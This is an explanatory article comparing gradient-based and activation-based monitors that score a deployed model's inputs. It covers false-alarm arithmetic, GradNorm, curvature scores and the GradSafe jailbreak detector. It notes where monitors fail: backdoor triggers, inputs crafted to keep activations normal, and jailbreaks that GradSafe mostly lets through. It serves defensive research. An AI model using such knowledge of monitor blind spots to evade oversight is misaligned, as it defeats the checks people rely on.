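# Gradients or activations: which internal signals should monitor a deployed AI model?

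## The two kinds of signal and how they are related

A runtime monitor is a system that scores each input or output of a deployed AI model and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. AI companies use monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not make it refuse all of them. Many monitors read only text, but others use one of two kinds of signal from inside the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes whenever it answers a request. Gradients and related quantities describe how the model's error on a particular input would change if its weights changed slightly, and they take extra computation. Researchers have used both kinds to detect harmful requests and inputs on which a model behaves abnormally, and it is not obvious which works better.

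### Known harms and unfamiliar behaviour

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Google DeepMind built to catch people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The team ran requests labelled harmful or harmless through the model and trained a small classifier, called an activation probe, on the resulting activations. In use, the probe scores each new request, and a score above a threshold can set off a countermeasure before the model goes on with its answer. This is harm detection, in which the designers know what they are looking for and have examples of it.

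Anomaly detection needs no examples of the fault. The designers have only a trusted set of examples on which they know the model behaves normally, and the monitor flags whatever departs from it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), for instance, fitted detectors to the distribution of a model's activations on trusted prompts. A common test case is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A defender who does not know the trigger has no examples of the behaviour to label.

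Computer security has the same split. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, separates systems that look for signatures of known attacks from systems that treat anything unusual as suspect. Signature systems have trouble detecting attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly systems may catch new attacks, but an attacker can sometimes train a self-learning system to treat his activity as normal. They also flag many things that are unusual but harmless. For an AI model, a harmless request in a rare dialect may be far from the trusted set, and a request for help with fraud may look like an ordinary business letter.

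"Unusual" can also mean two different things. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the model was trained on. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is instead about outputs that the model produces for an unusual reason. Its example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief is going to tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture by a different internal route. The output looks normal and the input may too, so a monitor that checks only text or pictures has little evidence that anything is wrong. Conversely, a model may process a very strange input in its ordinary way.

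### Counting a monitor's mistakes

At a given threshold, a monitor's true positive rate is the share of bad inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that a random bad input scores higher than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

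Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015) note in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* that the AUROC does not depend on how rare a disease is. It does not depend on how rare harmful requests are either, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor which gives only a yes or a no flags 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.99. In a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is real.

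Axelsson did the same calculation for a medical test before applying it to intrusion alarms. He cites studies of people who supervise power stations, mills and ships, which suggest that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In the example above, getting false warnings down to even half of the total would require a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the example's rate.

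An AUROC of 0.99 is not enough to tell whether a monitor can do that. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AUROC is one minus the average false positive rate over thresholds set at each harmful request's score. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore means an average false positive rate of 1%, but monitors with the same average can perform very differently at a strict threshold. One such monitor might score every harmful request above 99% of the harmless ones but below the other 1%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would catch no harmful requests. Another might score 99% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the remaining 1% below every harmless one. At the same false positive rate, it would catch 99% of harmful requests.

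When bad inputs are rare, some researchers switch to the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. McDermott and colleagues dispute that rarity alone justifies the switch. The precision-recall area gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores, which suits a team that can review only its top few alarms but not one that is most concerned about missed cases. For a monitor, the true positive rate at a stated, very low false positive rate is usually more informative than either area.

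Very low false positive rates are hard to measure. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study, tested a commercial service that screens messages for six kinds of harm, including romance scams and bullying. On English text, the AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00. In three of the six categories the service flagged no harmless messages, but each category had only a little over a hundred harmless messages, so the actual false positive rate could still be 3%. If 1% of real messages are harmful, a cautious estimate is that about 20% of the alarms in those three categories would be correct, and about 8% in the worst category. Performance also depends heavily on the threshold. In the gambling category the AUROC was 1.000, but the service's own rule for taking action still missed 14% of the harmful messages.

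A monitor's false positive rate also depends on the traffic it sees. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of its monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from one public collection of chats. With the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the messages in a second collection.

### Weights, activations, loss and gradients

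A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of its arithmetic is multiplication by large tables of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally for a particular input, so they differ between requests. Comparing a model's weights before and after training can reveal what the training did, but this describes the model as a whole and is not runtime monitoring.

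The simplest kind of layer, a linear layer, multiplies a list of activations h by its weight table W to get a list of outputs z. For example, if W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the input h = (1, 2) gives z = (2, 2). If this is the last layer of a language model with a vocabulary of only two tokens (words or pieces of words), z contains one score for each token. The model turns these scores into probabilities, and since the scores are equal, each token gets 0.5.

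The loss measures how badly the output fits a chosen target. For language models, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target token. If the target here is the second token, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The parameter gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, but a monitor uses it only as a measurement.

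A gradient is a slope, and it changes as the weights change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends in each direction of weight space. In the tiny layer, adding 0.5 to both of the weights that multiply the 2 in h raises both scores to 3. The probabilities stay at 0.5 and the loss does not change, so this direction is flat. If we instead add 0.5 to the upper weight and subtract 0.5 from the lower, the scores become 3 and 1, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 2.13. The slope alone accounts for a rise of 1.0, and the other 0.43 comes from curvature.

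Some gradient-based monitors also use the curvature of the loss. An influence function, for example, estimates how strongly the model's behaviour on one example is tied, through the weights, to its behaviour on another. Its classical form takes the dot product of the two examples' gradients after giving less weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply.

### The gradient as an outer product

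A short calculation links gradients to activations using the error signal d, which measures how fast the loss changes as each output of the layer changes. At the last layer of a language model, d is the predicted probability of each token, with 1 subtracted for the target token (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024, *Backward Lens*). In the example, d = (0.5, 0.5 − 1) = (0.5, −0.5). For earlier layers, backpropagation carries the error back from the loss through the weights in between, one layer at a time.

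Pick a single weight, the one that connects input j to output i. If it grows by a small amount ε, output i grows by ε × h_j, and no other output of the layer changes. The loss then changes by d_i × ε × h_j. So the gradient for this weight is d_i × h_j, and the gradient for the whole table is every entry of d times every entry of h. Mathematicians call this the outer product of d and h. With the numbers above:

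| | input h₁ = 1 | input h₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| output 1, d₁ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| output 2, d₂ = −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The gradient table has a lot of redundancy. For a weight table of 4,096 by 16,384, the gradient for one token has 67 million entries, but they can all be computed from the 20,480 numbers in d and h.

The size of the gradient can also be computed from d and h. The norm of a list or table of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the norm of the gradient is always the norm of d times the norm of h. The squares of the numbers in the gradient above are 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 2.5, so its norm is about 1.58. The squared norm of h is 1 + 4 = 5 and that of d is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and 5 × 0.5 is also 2.5. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) uses this rule to get the gradient norm for each example in a batch with almost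 no extra computation once backpropagation has run. The rule also gives a simple formula for the size of the gradient at the last layer of an image classifier.

A prompt has many tokens, however, and the layer applies the same weights to each of them. The gradient for the prompt is the sum of the tokens' outer products, and the simple rule for norms breaks down, because tokens can reinforce or cancel one another. If a second token had the same h = (1, 2) and the opposite error (−0.5, 0.5), the sum would be zero, although each token alone contributes a gradient of norm 1.58. The correct expression appears in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024). For every pair of tokens t and u, multiply the dot product of their activations by the dot product of their errors, then add up the results:

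squared norm = Σ over t and u of (h_t · h_u) × (d_t · d_u)

For a monitor this means that the usual gradient blends the whole prompt into one table, whereas the activations remain available token by token.

### The same information, read differently

One factor in the outer product, h, is an activation. Backpropagation computes the other factor, d, from the weights, the activations and the target. Anyone who has the model and the input can therefore compute both signals, and in principle neither full signal holds information that the other lacks. But the activations of a single middle layer may have lost some information about the input, and a gradient reduced to its norm certainly has. Curvature also uses a set of reference examples, which a detector that works on activations can use too.

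How easily a detector can extract information matters a great deal in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In classical information theory, the encrypted text contains as much information as the plain text because an observer with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an observer with limited computation can learn almost nothing from it. They define usable information relative to a class of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and under this definition computation can create usable information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take a similar view of training data, in which the amount of structure in the data depends on the observer's computing power.

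Computing a gradient can act as a small decryption of this kind. Suppose one activation and one component of the error each equal +1 or −1, and an input is harmful exactly when the two have the same sign. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, cannot separate harmful from harmless inputs when it gets the two numbers separately. The gradient contains their product, which is +1 for every harmful input and −1 for every other. Computing a gradient can also make harm harder to detect. When the model is almost certain of the target token, d is close to zero, and so is the gradient, whatever the activations are, even though a linear probe might have easily detected the harm from those activations.

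There is a reasonable case for using gradients even though they contain no new information. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that adversaries can craft inputs that produce harmful behaviour while the activations keep a normal pattern, and that a detector that works through the weights may not fail on the same inputs. Whether it fails has to be tested, and an attacker could also try to make the gradients look normal.

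Gradients also depend on the target, so they can change while the input, weights and activations stay the same. Suppose the tiny model now gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with the same h = (1, 2). If the target is the first token, d is (−0.1, 0.1) and the gradient has norm 0.32. If the target is the second token, d is (0.9, −0.9) and the norm is 2.85, nine times as large. A target that splits the probability evenly gives a norm of 1.26.

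During training, the data supply the target. At runtime nobody knows the right answer, so the designer of a gradient monitor has to pick a target. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the model's own prediction, reasoning that the monitor should examine what the model did. The choice can affect the results. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, compared scores for detecting images unlike a classifier's training data. Two of the scores averaged the size of the gradient over all possible labels and differed only in how they weighted each label. The AUROC, averaged over six pairings of image collections, was 0.825 with equal weights and 0.926 with labels weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, though results varied a good deal between pairings.

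## GradNorm and the size of the gradient on unfamiliar images

An image classifier always picks one of its own categories, so one trained on animals will label a photograph of a car as an animal, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many scores for spotting such out-of-distribution images, and before 2021 most used the classifier's output or its activations. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed GradNorm, a score that uses the parameter gradient instead. A year later, another group showed that a monitor can get the same score, and sometimes a better one, without computing a gradient.

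### How GradNorm scores an image

Huang and colleagues compared the model's output with a uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. Their loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. GradNorm is the L1 norm of the gradient of this loss at the last layer, meaning the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

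On a familiar image, the model usually puts most of its probability on one class. This distribution is far from uniform, so the gradient is large. On an unfamiliar image, the probabilities tend to be more even, so the gradient is smaller. A monitor based on GradNorm would therefore raise an alarm when the score is low.

The main test used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar images came from four other collections of natural species, scenes and textures. Huang and colleagues reported the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), where the "positives" are the familiar images. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to let 95% of familiar images through, so lower is better.

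GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7% over the four collections. The energy score, the best of the earlier methods in the comparison, did worse, at 71.0%. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the model's class scores. GradNorm's AUROC was also better, at 0.863 against 0.827. But a monitor with these results would still miss more than half of the unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of the familiar ones.

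The comparison included only one method based on distances between activations. This method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's activations are from each class's average, adjusting for how widely they normally vary. Its AUROC was only 0.620, and Huang and colleagues suspected that 1,000 classes were too many for it to model well. Outperforming such a weak method is little evidence that gradients are better than activations in general.

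GradNorm worked better with the last layer's gradient than with the gradient of all layers together, which had an AUROC of 0.811, and it did worst with the earliest block of layers. Changing the target to the model's own top class gave familiar images the smaller gradients, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of unfamiliar images. GradNorm also got worse as networks grew. In one family of models, tripling the width of a 101-layer network lowered the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.789.

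### The same score without a gradient

At the last layer, the gradient is the outer product of the error signal and the activations h that enter the layer. With a uniform target, the error for each class is its predicted probability p minus 1/C. The absolute values in an outer product add up to the L1 norm of one factor times the L1 norm of the other, which gives

score = (1/T) × ‖h‖₁ × Σ over classes of |1/C − p|

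Here T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even, and Huang and colleagues kept it at 1.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a familiar image the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the L1 norm of h is 20. The differences from 1/3 add up to about 1.133, and multiplying by 20 gives a score of about 22.7. For an unfamiliar image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a norm of 15, the differences add up to about 0.133 and the score is about 2.0. Both scores use only the probabilities and h, which the model computes when it classifies the image, so neither needs a backward pass.

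Huang and colleagues derived this formula themselves and saw it as a strength, because the score combines information from the activations and the output. On their ImageNet test, the activation factor alone had an AUROC of 0.747, the output factor alone 0.817, and their product 0.863.

Igoe and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same formula. They trained classifiers on three collections of small images (handwritten digits, house numbers and ten kinds of object) and tested each on the other two collections, making six pairs. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.906 with the last layer's gradient and 0.892 with the gradient of all layers. The output factor alone, with no gradient or activation norm, averaged 0.935 and beat last-layer GradNorm on five of the six pairs. These results show that GradNorm's gradient was unnecessary on these images, but they do not prove that the output factor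 is better in general, because the averages differ by less than the results vary between pairs.

To see whether GradNorm's particular recipe mattered, the group also invented a gradient score of its own, ExGrad. This is the probability-weighted average of gradient sizes from the previous section. At the last layer it has a simple formula too:

ExGrad = (2/T) × ‖h‖₁ × Σ over classes of p(1 − p)

For the two images above, this gives 7.4 and 19.8, so ExGrad is higher for the unfamiliar one. The output factor rises when the model is unsure, but the activation norm tends to be lower on unfamiliar images, so the two partly cancel. ExGrad did slightly better than GradNorm on the small images and much worse on ImageNet, where its AUROC was 0.694. Igoe and colleagues could not explain the drop. Using all layers raised ExGrad's average on the small images by only 0.001.

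The output factor alone also had a lower AUROC on ImageNet, 0.816 against 0.864 for GradNorm. Large classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, which may be why the activations were more useful there. Igoe and colleagues used the activations without a gradient by multiplying the L1 norm of h by the energy score. This raised the AUROC to 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four collections of unfamiliar images. Another norm reached 0.917, but they found it by searching on the test images, so that figure is probably too high.

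Igoe and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for why gradients should work. Lee and AlRegib had suggested in 2020 that unfamiliar images produce large gradients because the network has to learn new features to handle them. Igoe and colleagues objected that a network can fit a single image to a uniform target just by making its output flatter, without learning anything about the image. So they built a score whose loss also included one familiar training image from each class, which meant the network had to fit the new image while still classifying the others correctly. If the need for new features made the gradients large, using all layers should have helped. Instead, the AUROC was 0.787 with all layers and 0.925 with only the last.

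The formula and the experiments show that GradNorm's success does not come from information in the gradients that the forward pass lacks. The formula alone proves this for the last-layer version, and the evidence for the version that uses all layers is that it did no better than the last-layer one.

GradNorm also looks worse in a broader test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods under common rules and tuned their settings on separate images. It divided the unfamiliar images into a "near" group that is hard to detect and a "far" group that is easier. The table compares GradNorm's AUROC with that of the simplest score, the probability of the model's top class.

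| Familiar images | Near: GradNorm | Near: top probability | Far: GradNorm | Far: top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

GradNorm wins only one of the eight comparisons, the one closest to the test in the original paper. On CIFAR-10, the ten-object collection, it is barely better than guessing. Igoe and colleagues measured 0.913 and 0.995 on two of the four collections in the far group, using a different classifier trained on the same images, so the score seems to depend heavily on the network. No method won everywhere in the benchmark, but GradNorm can fall so far behind the model's own confidence that it is a poor choice of monitor without careful testing on the model it will monitor.

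### Curvature and layer-by-layer scores

Igoe and colleagues left open whether gradients are useful in some other way. GradNorm reduces the gradient of one layer to a single number, which discards its direction and any differences between layers. The simple formula also applies only to a layer that handles one list of activations per input, whereas a language model's gradient is a sum over many tokens.

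The size of a gradient doesn't show which weights it involves. Suppose a model has three weights, and its gradients on familiar images always have the form (a, b, 0). Two new images with gradients (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) would have gradients of the same size, but only the second has a nonzero entry for the third weight, which never happens with familiar images.

Curvature-weighted scores use this difference. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) starts from the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian but needs only first derivatives. Its leading directions are the weight changes that most affect the model's predictions on its training data. The score is roughly the squared norm of the new input's gradient minus the squared norm of the part along those directions. In the example,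 the first image scores 25 − 25 = 0 and the second scores 25 − 9 = 16.

The reasoning is that the training data constrain the weights well in the leading directions and poorly in the others. If a prediction is sensitive to a poorly constrained direction, many models that fit the training data equally well would give different answers, so the prediction is less trustworthy. The full matrix is far too large to store, so Sharma and colleagues estimate its leading directions using random compression, called sketching.

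Sharma and colleagues' method generally matched or beat other curvature scores. They also compared it with groups of separately trained networks and with the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. On CIFAR-10, their method did worse than entropy when it used the whole network. Restricting it to the last 15% of the layers helped, which fits what both GradNorm's developers and its critics found. Sharma and colleagues did not compare their method with distance scores on activations.

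Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, reduced the memory such a score needs and applied it to networks with up to 200 million parameters. Given the same memory, their score beat the other methods in most of the tests, but it was again compared only with curvature scores and groups of networks. Its AUROC varied widely. It was 0.95 when the familiar images were faces and the unfamiliar ones were food, but only 0.54 for CIFAR-10 against the similar CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with some classes held out of training as the unfamiliar images, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.83. For a small network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing, it was 0.26, so the score usually ranked the clothing as more familiar than the digits.

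The case for gradients is stronger in generative models, which estimate how likely an image is instead of assigning it to a class. The likelihood itself is the obvious score, but it often fails because these models can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the images they were trained on. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, used the gradient of the log-likelihood. They expected it to be small on familiar images, because training has already adjusted the weights to fit them, and large on unfamiliar ones. This pattern is the reverse of GradNorm's, which uses a target that the model never trained on.

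The gradient also has a mathematical advantage over the likelihood. Dauncey and colleagues proved that converting an image to another colour system does not change the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights, although it can change the likelihood a good deal.

Ideally, their score would use the Fisher matrix to rescale the gradient, so that weights that typically have large gradients did not dominate. But storing the matrix for their model of 44 million parameters would take about 7,700 terabytes. They instead computed a separate gradient norm for each layer and recorded how the logarithm of each norm varied on familiar images. An image is suspicious when its norms, taken together, would be improbable for a familiar image. The norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a single total would mostly reflect the largest.

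With one type of generative model, this score beat a test based on unusually high or low likelihoods in 17 of 20 pairings of image collections. For a model trained on traffic signs and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.347 to 0.986. The score did worse with models trained on more varied images. With a model trained on small ImageNet pictures, the AUROC was 0.300 for faces and 0.438 for CIFAR-10. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector should be expected to separate ImageNet from CIFAR-10, since both contain ordinary photographs of similar things. Scoring five images from the same source together helped a lot, but a monitor that has to judge each request separately can't do this. With a second type of model, neither method was consistently better. The results show that gradients can improve on likelihoods, but Dauncey and colleagues did not compare gradients with any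 activation score.

### Gradient direction against activations

*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) directly compares the two signals by running the same detection methods on reduced gradients and on the usual activations or outputs. Gradients of images from the same class tend to point in similar directions, so Wu and colleagues used the average gradient of each class as a reference direction. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, this reduced a gradient with millions of entries to 1,000 numbers, one for each reference direction.

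Their headline result, on a standard ImageNet classifier called ResNet50, is an FPR95 11.15 points lower than the best earlier method's, achieved by combining gradients with activations. Gradients alone averaged 23.03%, compared with 30.70% for activations. That improvement came entirely from one collection of scenes, Places, where the gradient version missed no unfamiliar images and the activation version missed 33%. Over the other three collections, the averages are 30.7% for gradients and 29.8% for activations. On one of these, SUN, the gradient version missed 45% of unfamiliar images and the activation version missed 24%.

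The results on three other networks are better evidence because they do not depend on a perfect score. On those networks, the best gradient version had an FPR95 about 5 to 7 points lower than the best activation or output version. But most of the gradient versions also include a small classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on the reduced gradients, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

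One of their methods avoids this problem. It measures the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours among the training examples, with no extra classifier. On all four networks, it missed fewer unfamiliar images with gradients than with activations. But on two of the networks, the activation version was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of about 0.5 or below. The gradient version is also slow. It takes about three-quarters of a second per image on ResNet50, nearly all of it for the backward pass.

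A more recent method, *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025), uses the direction of the gradient. It finds the main directions among the class-average gradients and measures what share of a new gradient's length lies along them. A low share marks the image as unfamiliar. In the three-weight example, the share is 1 for (3, 4, 0) and 0.6 for (3, 0, 4), ignoring a step that first subtracts the overall average. Unlike GradNorm, this score stays the same if the whole gradient doubles in size.

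GradPCA had the highest average AUROC in a comparison that included two distance scores on activations. Its main advantage was consistency, since it ranked among the top three methods in almost all of the six settings, although other methods sometimes beat it.

Seleznova and colleagues found that results depended strongly on how the network had learned its features. Methods that check whether an input fits the normal pattern, including GradPCA and the activation distances, did best on networks first trained on a large, general collection of images. Methods that look for signs of abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, did better on networks trained only for the task. These two groups do not match the split between gradient and activation methods. Developers train language models on very broad data, so the first group of methods may suit these models better, but the experiments covered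 only image classifiers.

Some methods now combine the two signals. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses gradients to find the activations that make the model overconfident on unfamiliar images, then suppresses them. Methods that use only the forward pass have also kept improving. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reshapes activations before scoring them, and its method was the only one of 21 to finish in the top three on every dataset and network tested. A gradient monitor therefore has to beat much stronger activation methods than the one GradNorm was compared with in 2021.

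*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that activation methods measure whether an image's activations are unusual, not whether the image itself is. A classifier trained only on familiar images may never learn the features that distinguish unfamiliar ones, and the best way to measure distance depends on which unfamiliar images appear. Gradient directions probably have the same weakness, because they come from the same classifier and the same familiar images.

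## GradSafe and the gradient pattern of harmful prompts

The best-known gradient monitor for chat models, *GradSafe*, uses the direction of the gradient and ignores its size. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) designed it to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's training to refuse. The method needs only four example prompts, two harmful and two harmless, and no further training of the model. They tested it on the chat version of Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights.

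### How GradSafe scores a prompt

GradSafe always uses "Sure" as the target reply, so the gradient shows which weight changes would make the model more likely to begin its answer that way. If the model has learned to refuse a request, those changes have to counteract the refusal training. Xie and colleagues therefore expected harmful prompts to have similar gradients on some of the weights, even when the prompts had little in common.

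To find those weights, GradSafe splits the gradient of every weight table into rows and columns, which gives 2,498,560 slices for Llama-2 7B. It compares slices by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two norms. The similarity is 1 when two slices point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

The selection has three steps:

1. Average the slice over the two harmful prompts to get a reference.
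2. Compute the cosine similarity between this reference and the same slice for each of the four prompts.
3. Subtract the harmless prompts' average similarity from the harmful prompts' average, and keep the slice if the gap is more than 1.

Suppose a slice has only two entries, and the harmful prompts give (3, 1) and (1, 3). The reference is (2, 2), and both harmful gradients have a similarity of 0.89 to it. If the harmless prompts give (−1, −2) and (1, −1), their similarities are −0.95 and 0, which average −0.47. The gap is 1.37, so GradSafe keeps the slice. If the harmless prompts had given (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both similarities would be 0 and the gap would be only 0.89, so GradSafe would drop the slice.

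Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a gap of more than 1 requires the harmless prompts' average similarity to be negative. Their gradients must therefore, on average, point at least partly away from the reference. The test of whether the two harmful prompts have similar gradients is weaker than it looks, because each prompt's gradient makes up half of the reference. Even two perpendicular gradient slices of equal length would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average.

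About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns pass, roughly 200,000 slices in total. To score a new prompt, GradSafe pairs it with "Sure", computes the gradient and averages the cosine similarities over these slices. It flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25. The backward pass makes this slow, and *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a latency of 3.2 seconds for GradSafe on the larger Llama-3 8B.

For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the error signal d and the activations h, so row i is h multiplied by the number d_i. The cosine similarity between that row for two prompts is therefore the similarity between their activations, with its sign flipped if the two values of d_i have opposite signs. In the same way, comparing columns compares the error signals. GradSafe is thus partly a comparison of activations, though the match is exact only where a single token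 contributes to the gradient.

### Results in 2024

Xie and colleagues used two sets of prompts. ToxicChat contains messages that real users sent to a chatbot, and about 7% of the messages in its test half are toxic. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to whittle a knife. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Guessing would score about the share of bad prompts in each set, which is 0.07 for ToxicChat and 0.44 for XSTest, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

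GradSafe scored 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest. Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 7B that Meta trained on about 10,000 labelled examples to detect unsafe text, scored 0.635 and 0.889. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.604 and 0.779. GPT-4 gave only yes-or-no answers, so Xie and colleagues compared it with GradSafe by F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored higher than GradSafe on XSTest (0.921 to 0.900) but lower on ToxicChat (0.604 to 0.707).

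GradSafe's false positive rate can be worked out from its precision and recall. On ToxicChat, GradSafe caught 67% of the toxic messages and flagged about 1.7% of the others. At these rates, if only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 250 would be real. GradSafe also flagged about 13% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are meant to be confusing.

The choice of harmful reference prompts matters somewhat. When Xie and colleagues drew two at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, so the pair behind the headline result did slightly better than average. Using all ten gave 0.932. Changing the harmless references made almost no difference.

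Xie and colleagues also tried GradSafe-Adapt, which uses labelled data to train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the cosine similarities. This raised the AUPRC on ToxicChat to 0.816. With a fifth of the training messages, GradSafe-Adapt did about as well as a Llama Guard retrained on all of them. It is in effect a probe on gradients, but Xie and colleagues did not run the natural comparison, a logistic regression on the activations.

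### The dependence on refusal training

Three of their other experiments help to show what the signal is. All used XSTest.

| Model | Paired reply | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat | "Sure" | 0.936 |
| Llama-2 chat | "I'm sorry" | 0.914 |
| Llama-2 chat | "I" | 0.687 |
| Llama-2 before chat and safety training | "Sure" | 0.574 |

GradSafe most likely detects a conflict with the model's own refusal training, an explanation Xie and colleagues also favour. If the gradients reflected a general understanding of harm, the model without safety training should have done better than 0.574, because it had already been trained on a great deal of text about crime and violence. The results with different replies also support this explanation. "Sure" and "I'm sorry" both relate to whether the model will refuse, and both work. "I", which could begin either a refusal or an offer of help, works much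 less well.

However, the chat version was also trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which could account for some of the difference between the two models. GradSafe's classifications differ from the model's own answers about safety. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-2 chat directly whether each XSTest prompt was safe, it labeled about three-quarters of the safe ones unsafe.

If a monitor depends on refusal training, it should mostly catch prompts that the model would refuse anyway. An independent comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, supports this. They ran nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama-3 8B, with and without various monitors. One set contained 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Without a monitor, 78 of these got a fully harmful answer. GradSafe blocked about 400 of the 1,000, but 77 still succeeded. WildGuard, a separate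 language model trained to classify prompts, cut the successes to 4, so the dangerous prompts were detectable.

Across all nine kinds of jailbreak, GradSafe let through 64% of the prompts and lowered the average success rate only from 23.7% to 22.4%. It helped more with one set of multi-turn conversations, where the success rate fell from 22.7% to 18.8%.

GradSafe may do worse on harms that a model was never trained to refuse, which is where a monitor is most needed. Suppose a bank wants to stop its chatbot from helping customers disguise the source of a payment, but the model has always treated such questions as ordinary bookkeeping. The model will readily answer "Sure", and there may be no refusal training for the gradient to conflict with. Swapping in two reference prompts about disguised payments might not help, since the problem is in the model. Nobody seems to have tested this directly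 by leaving one kind of harm out of a model's refusal training, but the result for the model without safety training suggests that GradSafe would be weak in such cases.

### Dropping the sign

*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept the reply "Sure" and the same four reference prompts but changed the comparison. Its method, GradCoo, splits the gradient by model component, such as an attention head, instead of by row and column. Within each component, it rescales the gradient by its standard deviation and takes the absolute value of every entry. The resulting values show which weights the prompt would change most, but not in which direction.

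GradCoo then takes the dot product of the new prompt's gradient with the harmful reference, s_u, and with the harmless reference, s_s. The component's score is

s_u / (s_u + s_s)

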